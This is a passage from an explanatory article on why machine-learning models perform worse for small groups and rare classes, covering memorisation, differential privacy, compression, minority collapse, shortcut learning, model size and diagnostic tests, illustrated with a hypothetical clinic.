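Measuring the score directly would require retraining a model without each example in turn, and repeating that many times. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) describes a method that needs less computation. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes, and gave each network a random 70% of the training images. For any image, about 1,400 networks had trained on it and about 600 hadn't, and the difference in accuracy on that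 image between the two groups estimates its score.

About 32% of the ImageNet training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The difference is modest but in the direction the theory predicts. Judged by eye, the high-scoring images were a mix of unusual and mislabelled pictures.

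The theory also implies that some test images should depend on the only training image of their kind. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs included 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of those depended strongly on just one training image.

In CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset with 100 classes, they removed every training image that belonged to such a pair, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72% to 45%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%. Part of the larger drop was expected because they had chosen those test images for their sensitivity to such removals. Some pairs, especially those with an influence above 0.4, were near-duplicates or photos from the same series, but more than 80%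 of the pairs were below that level and usually showed only similar objects. The experiment did not involve groups of people, so it supports the mechanism but does not measure its effect on patients or speakers.

### When fitting the rare cases doesn't help

The score reveals little about how much a network can store. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared the score with how well a network could fit random labels for the same images and found no correlation. A high score is still useful to know about for a rare patient, because it shows that the rest of the data didn't teach the network the image's label.

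Fitting rare training cases also doesn't guarantee good results on new ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) examined data in which a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label for most examples) fails for a minority. A small set of neurons let the networks get the minority's training examples right, but accuracy on new minority examples stayed poor. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that, in similar experiments, switching off such neurons improved test accuracy for the worst-served group in about 75% of cases. Feldman's argument assumes that getting one member of a subpopulation right makes the model more likely to get the others right. That assumption can fail if the network recognises a patient by an accidental detail of one scan.

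When the assumption holds, even features seen once can be useful in new combinations. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up the values of three small images, some of them characters that appeared exactly once in training. Networks that processed each image separately and then combined the results could handle sums that included two of these characters. They could do this only if they had fitted the training data, and they lost the ability under strong weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. Networks that processed the three images as a single picture did much worse. This suggests that a medical model might handle a rare illness in a rare kind of patient after seeing each separately, though adding up characters is very different from reading scans.

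Any method that limits memorisation, including strong weight decay, is therefore likely to harm performance on rare cases more than on common ones. Stopping training early may have the same effect. *TRAP* (2026), which studies memorisation in small language models, suggests that a model first learns what its examples have in common and fits the details specific to each one only if training continues.

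### The cost of private training

Differential privacy limits memorisation by guaranteeing that training gives nearly the same result whether or not one person's record is in the data. The probability of any outcome with the record may be at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a tiny allowance, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose models trained without a certain patient would classify that patient correctly 10% of the time. At ε = 1, models trained with the patient can do so at most about 27% of the time. At ε = 6, the formula sets no useful limit, because e⁶ is about 400. Small groups can still lose accuracy at that setting because of how the training works.

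For each example in a batch, training computes a gradient, the change to the parameters that would lower the loss on that example fastest. Ordinary training averages the gradients. Private training first shortens every gradient that exceeds a fixed length (called clipping), then adds random noise. In the clinic, a random batch of 256 patients includes about five from B, and roughly every second batch includes an ill B patient. The model is still often wrong about these patients, so their gradients are long, clipping shortens them the most, and the noise hides much of what is left.

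Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, first showed in neural networks that private training can reduce accuracy more for underrepresented groups. They took a set of handwritten digits and cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. After ordinary training, a network recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With private training at ε = 6.23, it still recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and under 3 for the common digits, while private training clipped every gradient to a length of at most 1. Clipping without noise left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the loss appeared only when noise was added too. When they trained a model to judge sentiment on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, private training reduced accuracy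 much more for the smaller group. Group size wasn't the only factor. In a test on wildlife photos, reptiles were fairly rare, but the privately trained model still recognised them well.

A more optimistic study in 2023 suggested that the extra performance loss mostly disappears if researchers choose the training settings specifically for private training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six datasets with small networks at ε = 5. Better settings often improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but didn't reliably remove the unequal loss. The effect also varied with the dataset and the measure. On US census data, for example, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUROC. Testing different settings also weakens the privacy guarantee, because each trial reveals a little about the data.

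Some methods adjust the clipping length during training. This can harm the minority if the length shrinks along with the majority's gradients, because the minority's longer gradients are then cut even more. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes a minimum clipping length to protect them. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) uses a mathematical analysis to trace private training's unequal effect on groups to differences in their features, clipping, and unequal group sizes. If that is right, changing the clipping alone won't make the effect equal.

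Private synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, has the same problem. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that modelling each group separately generally reduced the gap between groups, but under strong privacy it served the minority worse. This fits the error law, since a separate model can't learn from other groups' data. The noise added for privacy also distorts small counts proportionally more. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 typically shifts the clinic's count of 100 ill B patients by 20% and its count of 4,900 ill A patients by 0.4%.

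Recent work on large language models has looked more at stereotypes than at accuracy for small groups. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) finds that private training reduced stereotypes in tests that compare the probabilities a model assigns to different sentences, but not consistently in generated text, question answering or classification. These results don't show how much private training reduces accuracy for speakers of a small language.

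### The cost of compression

Companies often compress a trained model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, but compression reduces the detail the model can store. Pruning sets many of the parameters to zero, and quantisation stores each one with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks on ImageNet at each level of pruning. Removing half the parameters lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%, and removing 90% lowered it to 72.6%. At 90%, accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly more or less than the average. Quantisation produced fewer such classes, with 119 for one 8-bit version. Testing 1,000 classes at the 5% level gives about 50 positives by chance, so the 58 for a 16-bit version are no sign of a problem.

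ImageNet has roughly the same number of pictures in most classes, so this experiment doesn't show that rare classes lose the most. Pruning hurt performance on a set of difficult pictures. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the pictures on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed, compared with 9% of the others. Pruning probably removes some memorized labeling mistakes and some knowledge of unusual but valid cases, as Feldman's theory would suggest.

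Most of the recent work concerns languages. The first broad study, *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), covered models with 8 to 103 billion parameters and up to 23 languages, and found that quantisation affects languages differently. Many quantisation methods use a sample of text, called calibration data, to decide how to round the parameters, and that sample is often entirely English. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) used English calibration data to compress Qwen2.5-3B, a small model developed in China, to 3 bits. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose by a factor of 1.35 for English, 1.64 for French and 4.37 for Arabic.

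On a multiple-choice exam, compression lowered accuracy by about the same number of points in English (from 64.7% to 41.8%) and Korean (from 50.0% to 28.1%). But guessing among four options gives 25%, so the compressed model kept some ability in English and almost none in Korean. Thomas then added a small correction for each language, trained on 256 texts in under 20 minutes. The correction reversed at least 70% of the damage to perplexity for most languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, but on average it recovered only 28% of the lost accuracy, and 17% for a Llama model of similar size.

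Changing the calibration data can help as well. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) got the lowest perplexity with a multilingual sample, and found that the popular GPTQ method, which Thomas also used, was more sensitive to the choice of language than AWQ. Large models may have enough spare capacity to avoid the problem. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with a milder form of compression and found no disproportionate harm to its performance in languages other than English.

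Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, tested newer small models with a 4-bit method that needs no calibration data, so an English calibration sample cannot explain the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, before and after compression, on an exam with ten options per question, where guessing would score 10%.

| Language | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
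| English | 65.5 → 61.2 | 66.0 → 66.2 |
| Russian | 58.5 → 52.9 | 61.2 → 62.8 |
| Arabic | 48.6 → 37.2 | 55.4 → 52.7 |
| Hindi | 56.8 → 52.9 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
| Swahili | 49.2 → 42.0 | 29.9 → 23.0 |
| Yoruba | 23.0 → 18.2 | 3.6 → 2.4 |

Swahili lost more than English in both models, but rarer languages didn't always lose more. Gemma lost the most in Arabic, which has far more text online than Yoruba, and slightly less in Hindi than in English. A small loss in points can also hide poor performance. Qwen lost only 1.2 points in Yoruba because it was already below the guessing rate, often producing something other than a valid answer. Gemma lost 4.8 points in Yoruba, which was a fifth of its correct answers there, compared with a fifteenth in English. Step-by-step reasoning might have recovered some of the loss, but Soualhi turned it off in both models.

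A clinic that runs a compressed model should therefore repeat its audit on the compressed version. An audit of the original model may understate how many ill B patients the compressed one misses, even if the two have nearly the same average accuracy.

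## How training favours the majority

Under the error law above, a group's error falls as the model trains on more of its examples. But part of the clinic's gap may not shrink with more data, because the training procedure itself can limit how well the model learns group B. In that case, recruiting ten times as many patients in the same proportions could leave B about as badly served as before.

### One setting for two groups

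Suppose the model has a single setting t, such as how much a faint shadow on the scan counts towards a diagnosis. The best value is 0 for A patients and 1 for B patients, and each group's loss is the squared distance from its best value. Average-loss training then minimises

0.98 t² + 0.02 (t − 1)²

The slope of this curve is 1.96t + 0.04(t − 1), which is zero at t = 0.02. The loss there is 0.0004 for A and 0.96 for B. If the clinic had trained on A alone, B's loss would have been 1, so including 1,000 B patients reduced B's loss only slightly.

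With 500,000 patients, 10,000 of them from B, the formula is the same, and the clinic would only learn more precisely that t should be 0.02. The best t always equals B's share of the patients. If the clinic instead added 48,000 B patients to its original data, to match the 49,000 from A, t would move to 0.5 and both groups would have a loss of 0.25. That is much better for B and much worse for A, a trade-off that is unavoidable as long as both groups have to share one setting.

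### When the model can tell the groups apart

A neural network has many parameters, so it can treat scans differently. If a scan shows which group the patient belongs to, the network can learn to use t = 0 for scans like A's and t = 1 for scans like B's. Both losses then fall to zero, and so does the average.

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, prove that this holds generally if the group can be worked out from the input and the model is flexible enough to apply a different rule to each group. Suppose average-loss training produced a model that was worse for B than the best possible model for B. A combined model that used the old rule for A patients and the better rule for B patients would have a lower average loss, so the first model can't have minimized it. Large neural networks and decision trees of unlimited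 depth are flexible enough for this, but a simple linear formula usually isn't.

If a rule picks out 60% of B patients and no A patients, the trained model does as well on those 60% as the best model for B would. The other B patients look like A patients and may get a prediction that compromises between the two groups. The model doesn't need to recognise the group if the same scan means the same thing for both groups, since the scan then contains everything relevant to the diagnosis.

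This result may explain why, as Singh and colleagues point out, several comparisons found that special training for the worst-served group didn't consistently beat average-loss training in neural networks. But it applies only to the loss on the training data, and a network that fits its 1,000 B patients perfectly can still do badly on new ones because of the scarcity described in the previous section. The result also doesn't cover groups defined partly by the label, such as ill B patients, because a model would already have to know the diagnosis to recognise them.

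### Why rare classes get lower scores

The imbalance between classes has its own effect, which arises mostly in the last layer. When a model chooses among many classes, the last layer has a separate list of weights for each class, and the class with the highest total wins. Geometrically, the features and the weights are both arrows, and the total is

score = (length of weights) × (length of features) × (cosine of the angle between them)

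So a class can win because its weights point in the same direction as the image's features, or simply because its weights are long.

Each training image pulls the weights of its own class towards its features and pushes the weights of every other class away, more strongly the more probability the model wrongly gave that class. A class with 1,280 images therefore gets 256 times as many pulls as a class with five, and it usually ends up with longer weights. A class's score is the length of its weights times the length of the image's features times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the features have length 1, and the cosine is 0.8 for a rare class whose weights have length 1 and 0.5 for a common class whose weights have length 2. The rare class scores 0.8 and the common class scores 1.0, so the model picks the common class although the image matches the rare one better.

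Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained networks on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet cut down so that its 1,000 classes have between 5 and 1,280 images each. Classes with more images tended to have longer weight vectors. On a test set with equal numbers per class, accuracy was 65.9% for classes with more than 100 training images, 37.5% for those with 20 to 100, and 7.7% for those with fewer than 20. The problem remained when a network pretrained on the full ImageNet was used on a set of scene photographs, where accuracy was 45.7% on the common classes and 8.2% on the rare ones.

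To find out how much of this came from the last layer, they froze the features and retrained only that layer, with every class appearing equally often. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 7.7% to 27.0%, while accuracy on the most common classes dropped to 61.5%. The gap shrank from 58 points to 35, so the last layer was responsible for roughly 40% of it. (Retraining the whole network this way gave slightly lower accuracy on the rare classes and much lower accuracy on the common ones.) The remaining 35 points presumably come from having few examples of the rare classes. More recently, *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) attributed the bias towards common classes in object detection to the same difference in weight lengths.

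Some of the preference for common classes is reasonable. Suppose a scan shows a pattern that is five times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. At a clinic where one patient in ten is ill, a patient with this pattern has only a 36% chance of being ill. If half of the clinic's patients were ill, the chance would be 83%. A model trained on records from the clinic with the lower rate should score this scan 0.36, so it won't flag the patient at a threshold of 0.5. The score is right, but the threshold may be a poor choice when a missed illness is much worse than a false alarm.

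The last layer of the clinic's model has weights only for the diagnosis, not for group B, so this bias lowers the scores of ill patients in both groups. It can still cause more missed diagnoses in group B. If the model has learned group B's signs of illness less well, more of that group's ill patients will have middling evidence like this scan's, and a low starting probability pushes those patients' scores below the threshold.

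### When rare classes become indistinguishable

Under extreme imbalance, a network can lose the ability to tell rare classes apart. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) call this minority collapse in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, and they predicted it from a simplified network before observing it in real ones. The simplified network keeps the last layer but lets the features of each training image vary freely, as if the earlier layers could produce any features. The only limits are on the average squared length of the weights and of the features, and these play the role of weight decay.

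If all classes are the same size, the best solution gives every image in a class identical features. The weights of the classes point as far apart as possible, which for ten classes means an angle of about 96 degrees between any two. When some classes have fewer images, the angles between the rare classes' weights shrink. At a certain ratio between the sizes of the large and small classes, these angles reach zero, so the rare classes have the same weights and get the same score on every input.

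Confusing rare classes with one another barely raises the average loss. Suppose a dataset has seven classes with 5,000 images each and three with five each. A network that can tell that an image belongs to a rare class, but not which one, can give each rare class a probability of at most one third. The resulting loss is ln 3, or about 1.10, per rare image. Only 15 of the 35,015 images are rare, so the confusion adds just 0.0005 to the average loss. Keeping three separate directions for the rare classes would use part of the limited vector length, which can lower the loss more by separating the common classes.

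In tests on small photographs, Fang and colleagues saw the weights of the rare classes merge in two types of network. In one case, on the CIFAR-10 photo set with seven common classes, a network collapsed completely only when each common class had 5,000 images and each rare class had one. The ratio in ChestX-ray14 is 88 to 1, so complete collapse is probably uncommon in practice. But stronger weight decay causes it at lower ratios, and the rare classes' weights move closer together well before they merge.

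Another of their experiments separates the effect of training from that of scarcity. They gave each rare class the same five or six images throughout, and trained some networks with equally few images of each common class and others with 1,000 times as many. The extra images made the networks worse at the rare classes. On photographs of clothing, networks trained with the extra images had 6% to 34% accuracy on the rare classes, depending on the network and the number of common classes. Guessing at random among the ten classes would give 10%. The networks with the lowest accuracy mistook many rare items for common ones.

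Later theory has strengthened the prediction. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to examples of the same class, and derives an explicit threshold for the case of one common class and several equally rare ones. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the distortion goes away if training first averages the loss within each class and then averages over the classes, which suggests that the plain average over all examples is the cause. However, the proof lets the features take any values, so it shows only that the training images end up well separated. This does not guarantee that a new image from a class with five training images will be well separated too.

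### Shortcuts and the Waterbirds test

Training can also favour the majority when a model learns a shortcut that fails for smaller groups. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and other researchers made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, most waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake and most landbirds in front of a forest, so the model can use the background as a shortcut. The four combinations of bird and background form the groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, makes up little more than 1% of the training images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that performance on the rare combinations can be measured properly.

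If most training photos show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, a model that looks only at the background classifies most of them correctly, so its average loss is already low. A large enough network can also memorise the exceptions, and the training loss then does not distinguish it from a network that has learned to recognise birds. The network that memorised the exceptions still fails on new photos of waterbirds in a forest.

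Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, suggest that large networks learn whichever solution requires the least memorising. Their simulation has 3,000 examples, each with a noisy true signal and a much cleaner shortcut that agrees with the label in 90% of them. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise the other 300 examples. The true signal points the wrong way about 16% of the time, so a model that relies on it has to memorise about 480. The large models used the shortcut, which requires less memorising. If the shortcut agreed with the label only half the time, relying on it would mean memorising 1,500 examples. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups in this way, the largest models performed better on the worst-served group than the small ones did.

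The comparison also shows why more data in the same proportions doesn't help. With 30,000 examples, the counts would be 3,000 and 4,800, and the shortcut would still have the lower count. The simulation assumes that the shortcut is the less noisy signal, which isn't always true. Sagawa and colleagues note that a network might also rely on a shortcut because the true pattern is more complicated.

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites models for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that had learned to look for the chest drain doctors insert to treat it. Those models did poorly on patients without a drain, who are still waiting for treatment. Something similar could happen in the clinic if ill A patients were mostly scanned on one ward's machine and B patients went elsewhere.

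Shortcuts remain a problem for average-loss training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that uncorrected classifiers consistently did badly on the groups for which the shortcut failed. When the shortcut was simple, such as background brightness or a watermark, the models relied on it almost exclusively.

### Whether a larger model helps

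If large networks can memorise the exceptions, a smaller network might serve small groups better. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group was blond men. The researchers trained models of many sizes, each once on the ordinary average loss and once with reweighting, which counts errors on small groups more heavily. The table gives the error on the worst-served group.

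| Task | Training | Best smaller model | Models that fit every training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Average loss | over 50% | over 50% |
| Blond hair | Reweighted | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | Average loss | about 44% | about 44% |
| Waterbirds | Reweighted | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

With average-loss training, model size made almost no difference to error on the worst group, although the largest models had the lowest average error (4.6% for hair and 4.2% for birds). With reweighting, small models did much better on the worst group, but large ones lost the benefit. A small model can't memorise the rare images, so when their errors count heavily it has to learn to recognise the bird itself. A large model can reduce its error on every training image to zero, so the weights have little effect. For the simplest kind of classifier, Sagawa and colleagues show that training reaches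 the same solution with or without the weights. Strong weight decay, which stops the model from fitting every image, restored much of the benefit.

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that a larger model helps the smaller group or at least does it no harm, but they studied a different problem. Their model predicts a number, as in the blood pressure example, and they trained it on the average loss without reweighting. Their data contains no shortcut. The two groups have the same kinds of inputs, so the model can't distinguish them, but the inputs relate to the answer differently in each group. This is close to the single setting t, and a larger model can't avoid the compromise there either. It mostly reduces other errors, such as those from noise in the data.

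Sagawa and colleagues also found that larger models did no harm under average-loss training, so the two papers agree where they overlap. Maity and colleagues' conclusion has limits, however. In a purely linear model with little noise, extra parameters made predictions for the smaller group worse. When they simulated classification instead of predicting a number, larger models helped the smaller group if the two groups' patterns were broadly similar and harmed it if the patterns pointed in opposite directions. Sagawa and colleagues' formal proof applies only when the majority makes up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples.

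Experiments on a wider range of networks support the milder view for average-loss training. Pham, Chan and colleagues varied the depth and width of image and language models and found no setting in which a larger model clearly hurt the worst group. Larger pretrained models did better on the worst group in a language task and in Waterbirds, where going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer network cut that group's error by about 18%. Size made no significant difference on the celebrity photos, and it didn't help networks trained from scratch. Pretraining may matter because the network learns features of birds before it sees the misleading backgrounds.

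A clinic without group labels trains on the average loss, so it has little reason to choose a small model to help group B. If it has labels and reweights its patients, it should compare B's miss rate across several model sizes and weight decay strengths, because the model with the best average performance may show none of the improvement for B that reweighting was meant to produce.

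## Finding out which cause is at work

The clinic's 40% miss rate for group B could come from too few B patients, from training that favours group A, from a shortcut, from wrong diagnoses in the records, or from scans that show less of the illness in B patients. Each cause needs a different remedy. Most of the tests that distinguish them need only the clinic's existing data, some computing time and a few days of a doctor's work.

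### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts. Imagine that the clinic could draw a fresh set of 50,000 patients many times and train a model on each set. For any patient, the main prediction is the answer that most of these models give, and the best possible prediction is the answer that is right most often for patients with exactly that scan. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction. Bias is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the best possible one. (The word has its statistical sense here and implies no prejudice.) Variance is the error that arises when single models stray from the main prediction. For group g,

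error_g = noise_g + bias_g + variance_g

and the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in the three parts. The table applies this to three invented ill B patients and 100 models.

| Scan | Best possible answer | Models answering "ill" | Noise | Bias | Variance | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear signs of a rare form | Ill | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Signs that look harmless in group A | Ill | 20 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 80% |
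| No visible signs | Healthy | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 90% |

In the second row, variance lowers the error because the models that differ from the main prediction are the ones that classify the patient correctly. In the third row, even the best possible answer is wrong for this patient. The formula multiplies the noise by 2 × 0.9 − 1, where 0.9 is the share of models that give the best possible answer, so that the three parts add up to the real miss rate.

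More examples of patients like the first would reduce the variance. The second patient needs a more flexible model or a different training procedure, because 80 of the 100 models make the same mistake. For the third, the clinic would have to measure something new, such as a blood value. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between two groups, equalising their errors requires either extra information or worse predictions than possible for at least one group.

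The clinic can't sample new patients, but it can estimate the variance by bootstrapping. This means drawing several random samples of 50,000 records from its own data, allowing repeats, and training a model on each sample. If the models often disagree about B patients and rarely about A patients, B's variance is high. Bias and noise are harder to separate because nobody knows the best possible prediction.

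### What a learning curve can tell

A learning curve shows how a group's error changes with the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues fit each group's curve with the formula

error_g(n) = α n^(−β) + δ

which resembles the error law described earlier, without the term for other groups' data. The floor, δ, contains the noise and any bias that more data can't remove.

Suppose the clinic keeps all its A patients, trains with about 250, 500 and 1,000 B patients, and finds miss rates for B of 60%, 48% and 40%. The first doubling lowered the miss rate by 12 points and the second by 8, which is two thirds as much. Under the formula, each further doubling would also bring two thirds of the previous gain, so the next two would bring 5.3 and 3.6 points. All further gains would add up to 16 points, which puts the floor at 24%. Since A's miss rate is 10%, more B patients could remove up to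 16 points of the 30-point gap, but not the rest.

The estimated floor is unreliable because the clinic has only 100 ill B patients to test on. If the model had missed two fewer of them at the middle size, the rates would be 60%, 46% and 40%, and the floor would be about 36%. If it had missed two more, both gains would be 10 points and the curve would have no floor. Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is hard to estimate at practical sample sizes, and they averaged each point over 50 random splits of the data. Averaging steadies the curve, but the clinic still has only 100 ill B patients. It is safer to rely on whether the curve is still clearly falling at its right-hand end.

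Which data the clinic adds also matters. Chen and colleagues predicted ratings from 13,244 book reviews, 18% of them about books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. Adding reviews in the same proportions lowered both errors but did not close the gap. The fitted error floors were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggested that ratings of women's books were not inherently harder to predict. So they fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added only reviews of women's books. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's by the time there were equal numbers of reviews for each.

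In another of their examples, a model used US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It missed 44.8% of the women and 38.8% of the men who earned that much, and it wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3% of the other women and 11.1% of the other men. The fitted curves suggested that unlimited data would shrink the gap in misses from 6 points to about 4 and leave the gap in false positives at about 8. Comparing each person with the five most similar people in the data gave a noise estimate of 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. Men's incomes were harder to predict from these variables, so more data of the same kind wouldn't make the errors equal.

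Averages over a whole group can also hide where information is missing. Among managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, a far larger gap than in other jobs. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managers into finer job categories. They found a similar problem when predicting deaths in intensive care from doctors' and nurses' notes. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% to 30% across five ethnic groups, and their curves suggested that more notes wouldn't help. They recommended adding laboratory results and a more detailed history.

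### Telling bias from noise

Once the curve is flat, the remaining error is bias or noise. Noise is the same for every model that uses the same scans, so the clinic can tell them apart by comparing models. If a larger pretrained network, or training that gives B patients more weight, lowers B's miss rate on new patients, part of the remaining error was bias. A high miss rate on the B patients in the training set also points to bias, as with the single setting t above. A low miss rate there does little to rule out bias, because a large network can memorise its training data.

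If no model does better, noise becomes the likelier explanation, but an untried model might still do better. Another test is to show the same scans to two doctors who don't know the diagnosis. If they also miss many more ill patients in B than in A, the scans probably contain less information about B.

The clinic should also compute AUROC separately for each group before it trains anything. If the model ranks ill patients above healthy ones as reliably in B as in A, then its scores for B are just lower, and the threshold is the problem.

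### When a group's share is not the cause

A group's share of the data often has little effect on how well a model serves it. In the intensive care notes, Hispanic patients made up about 3% of the data and White patients 71%, yet Hispanic patients had the lowest error of the five groups. In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) compared models that write reports on chest X-rays, using MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital. White patients were the largest racial group, but none of the models served them best. Black patients got the best reports from almost every model, although the training data contained fewer than half as many images of them as of White patients. In a Spanish collection, patients over 65 had by far the most images but never got the best results.

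These scores measure how closely a report matches the radiologist's, so they may partly reflect how complicated each group's reports are. The test data also contained only 51 examples from Hispanic patients and 77 from Asian patients. Still, balancing the training data didn't reliably narrow the gaps between groups. On a score for clinically important errors, the gap between the best-served and worst-served racial groups was 15.3 points for a model trained with resampling by race, age and sex, and 8.0 for a similar model trained without it. On a measure of wording, the gap was 4.9 with resampling and 6.2 without.

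Networks trained on photo collections with equal numbers of images per class still recognise some classes much better than others, because some are easier to mistake for something else.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested directly how a group's share of the data affects accuracy. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then fine-tuned its last layer on 11 sets of equal size, raising the group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They repeated this for several ways of dividing the data in each of four datasets: chest X-rays, skin lesions, online comments and coloured handwritten digits. For each division, they fitted a straight line to the groups' accuracy against their share. In the three real datasets, the lines rose by between 0 and 14 points of accuracy as the share went from 0% to 100%. Accuracy on old patients'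 X-rays was the same whether the fine-tuning set contained only old patients or none, but the skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if fine-tuning had included none from it.

The usual explanations didn't predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the fine-tuning data. Patients with devices such as tubes or pacemakers made up less than 20% of the first training set, but increasing their share in fine-tuning did not reduce the model's loss on them. Groups that the first model served badly, and groups with a strong imbalance between classes, often didn't benefit either.

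### Latent separation

Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis, which is that a group's share of the data matters when the pretrained model already gives the group different features from everyone else. They measure separation with total variation distance, the largest difference, across all sets of feature values, between the proportions of two groups that fall in the set. It is 0 if the groups' features have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. They compare patients with the same label, so that a group doesn't look different just because more of its members are ill.

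Their theorem supports one half of the hypothesis, that low separation means the share has little effect. Suppose that the distance is at most ε, both between ill A and ill B patients and between healthy A and healthy B patients. Any last layer flags some set of feature values, so the proportion of ill B patients it flags is within ε of the proportion of all ill patients it flags, and likewise for healthy patients. The illness is equally common in the clinic's two groups, so B's accuracy is then within ε of the overall accuracy. This is true of a last layer trained on one mix of patients and of a last layer trained on another. Therefore

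change in B's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

With ε = 0.02 and an overall change of one point, changing the mix could move B's accuracy by at most five points.

The guarantee doesn't help the clinic, however. By the same argument, the two groups' miss rates can't differ by more than ε, the distance between ill A and ill B patients in the model's features. The miss rates differ by 30 points, so ε must be at least 0.30, and the theorem then allows B's accuracy to change by 60 points or not at all. The theorem can rule out a group's share as the cause only where the gap in miss rates is already small.

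For larger gaps, the evidence is the correlation that Alloula and colleagues found between separation and the effect of a group's share. It held when they fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch, with correlation coefficients between 0.33 and 0.93 and loss slopes up to ten times as steep. When they trained a model with a penalty on separation, separation fell by about 13% and the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00, a very small change in the right direction.

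The most practical test used two large pretrained models for chest X-rays. Both separated images more by X-ray angle and type of procedure than by age, ethnicity or sex. As the hypothesis predicts, balancing the fine-tuning data by angle or procedure raised average accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by sex or race had almost no effect.

The study divided the data into only two groups each time, such as White and non-White, so finding that the split doesn't matter is weak evidence about any one ethnic group. The total amount of data was fixed, so a larger share for one group always meant less for the other, whereas collecting more data for one group needn't reduce the other's. Estimates of the distance are unreliable and too high for small samples, and one group had only 60 skin images. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse the result to justify not investing in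 data from marginalised groups.

The clinic can run the same experiment by fine-tuning the last layer on 900 patients each time, with B's share at 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and testing on the remaining B patients. If B's miss rate barely changes, the clinic has little reason to think that more B patients would help this model. To judge the separation, it should compare ill B patients with ill A patients and then repeat the calculation with 100 random A patients in B's place, since there will be some distance even for a random group.

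### When the labels are wrong

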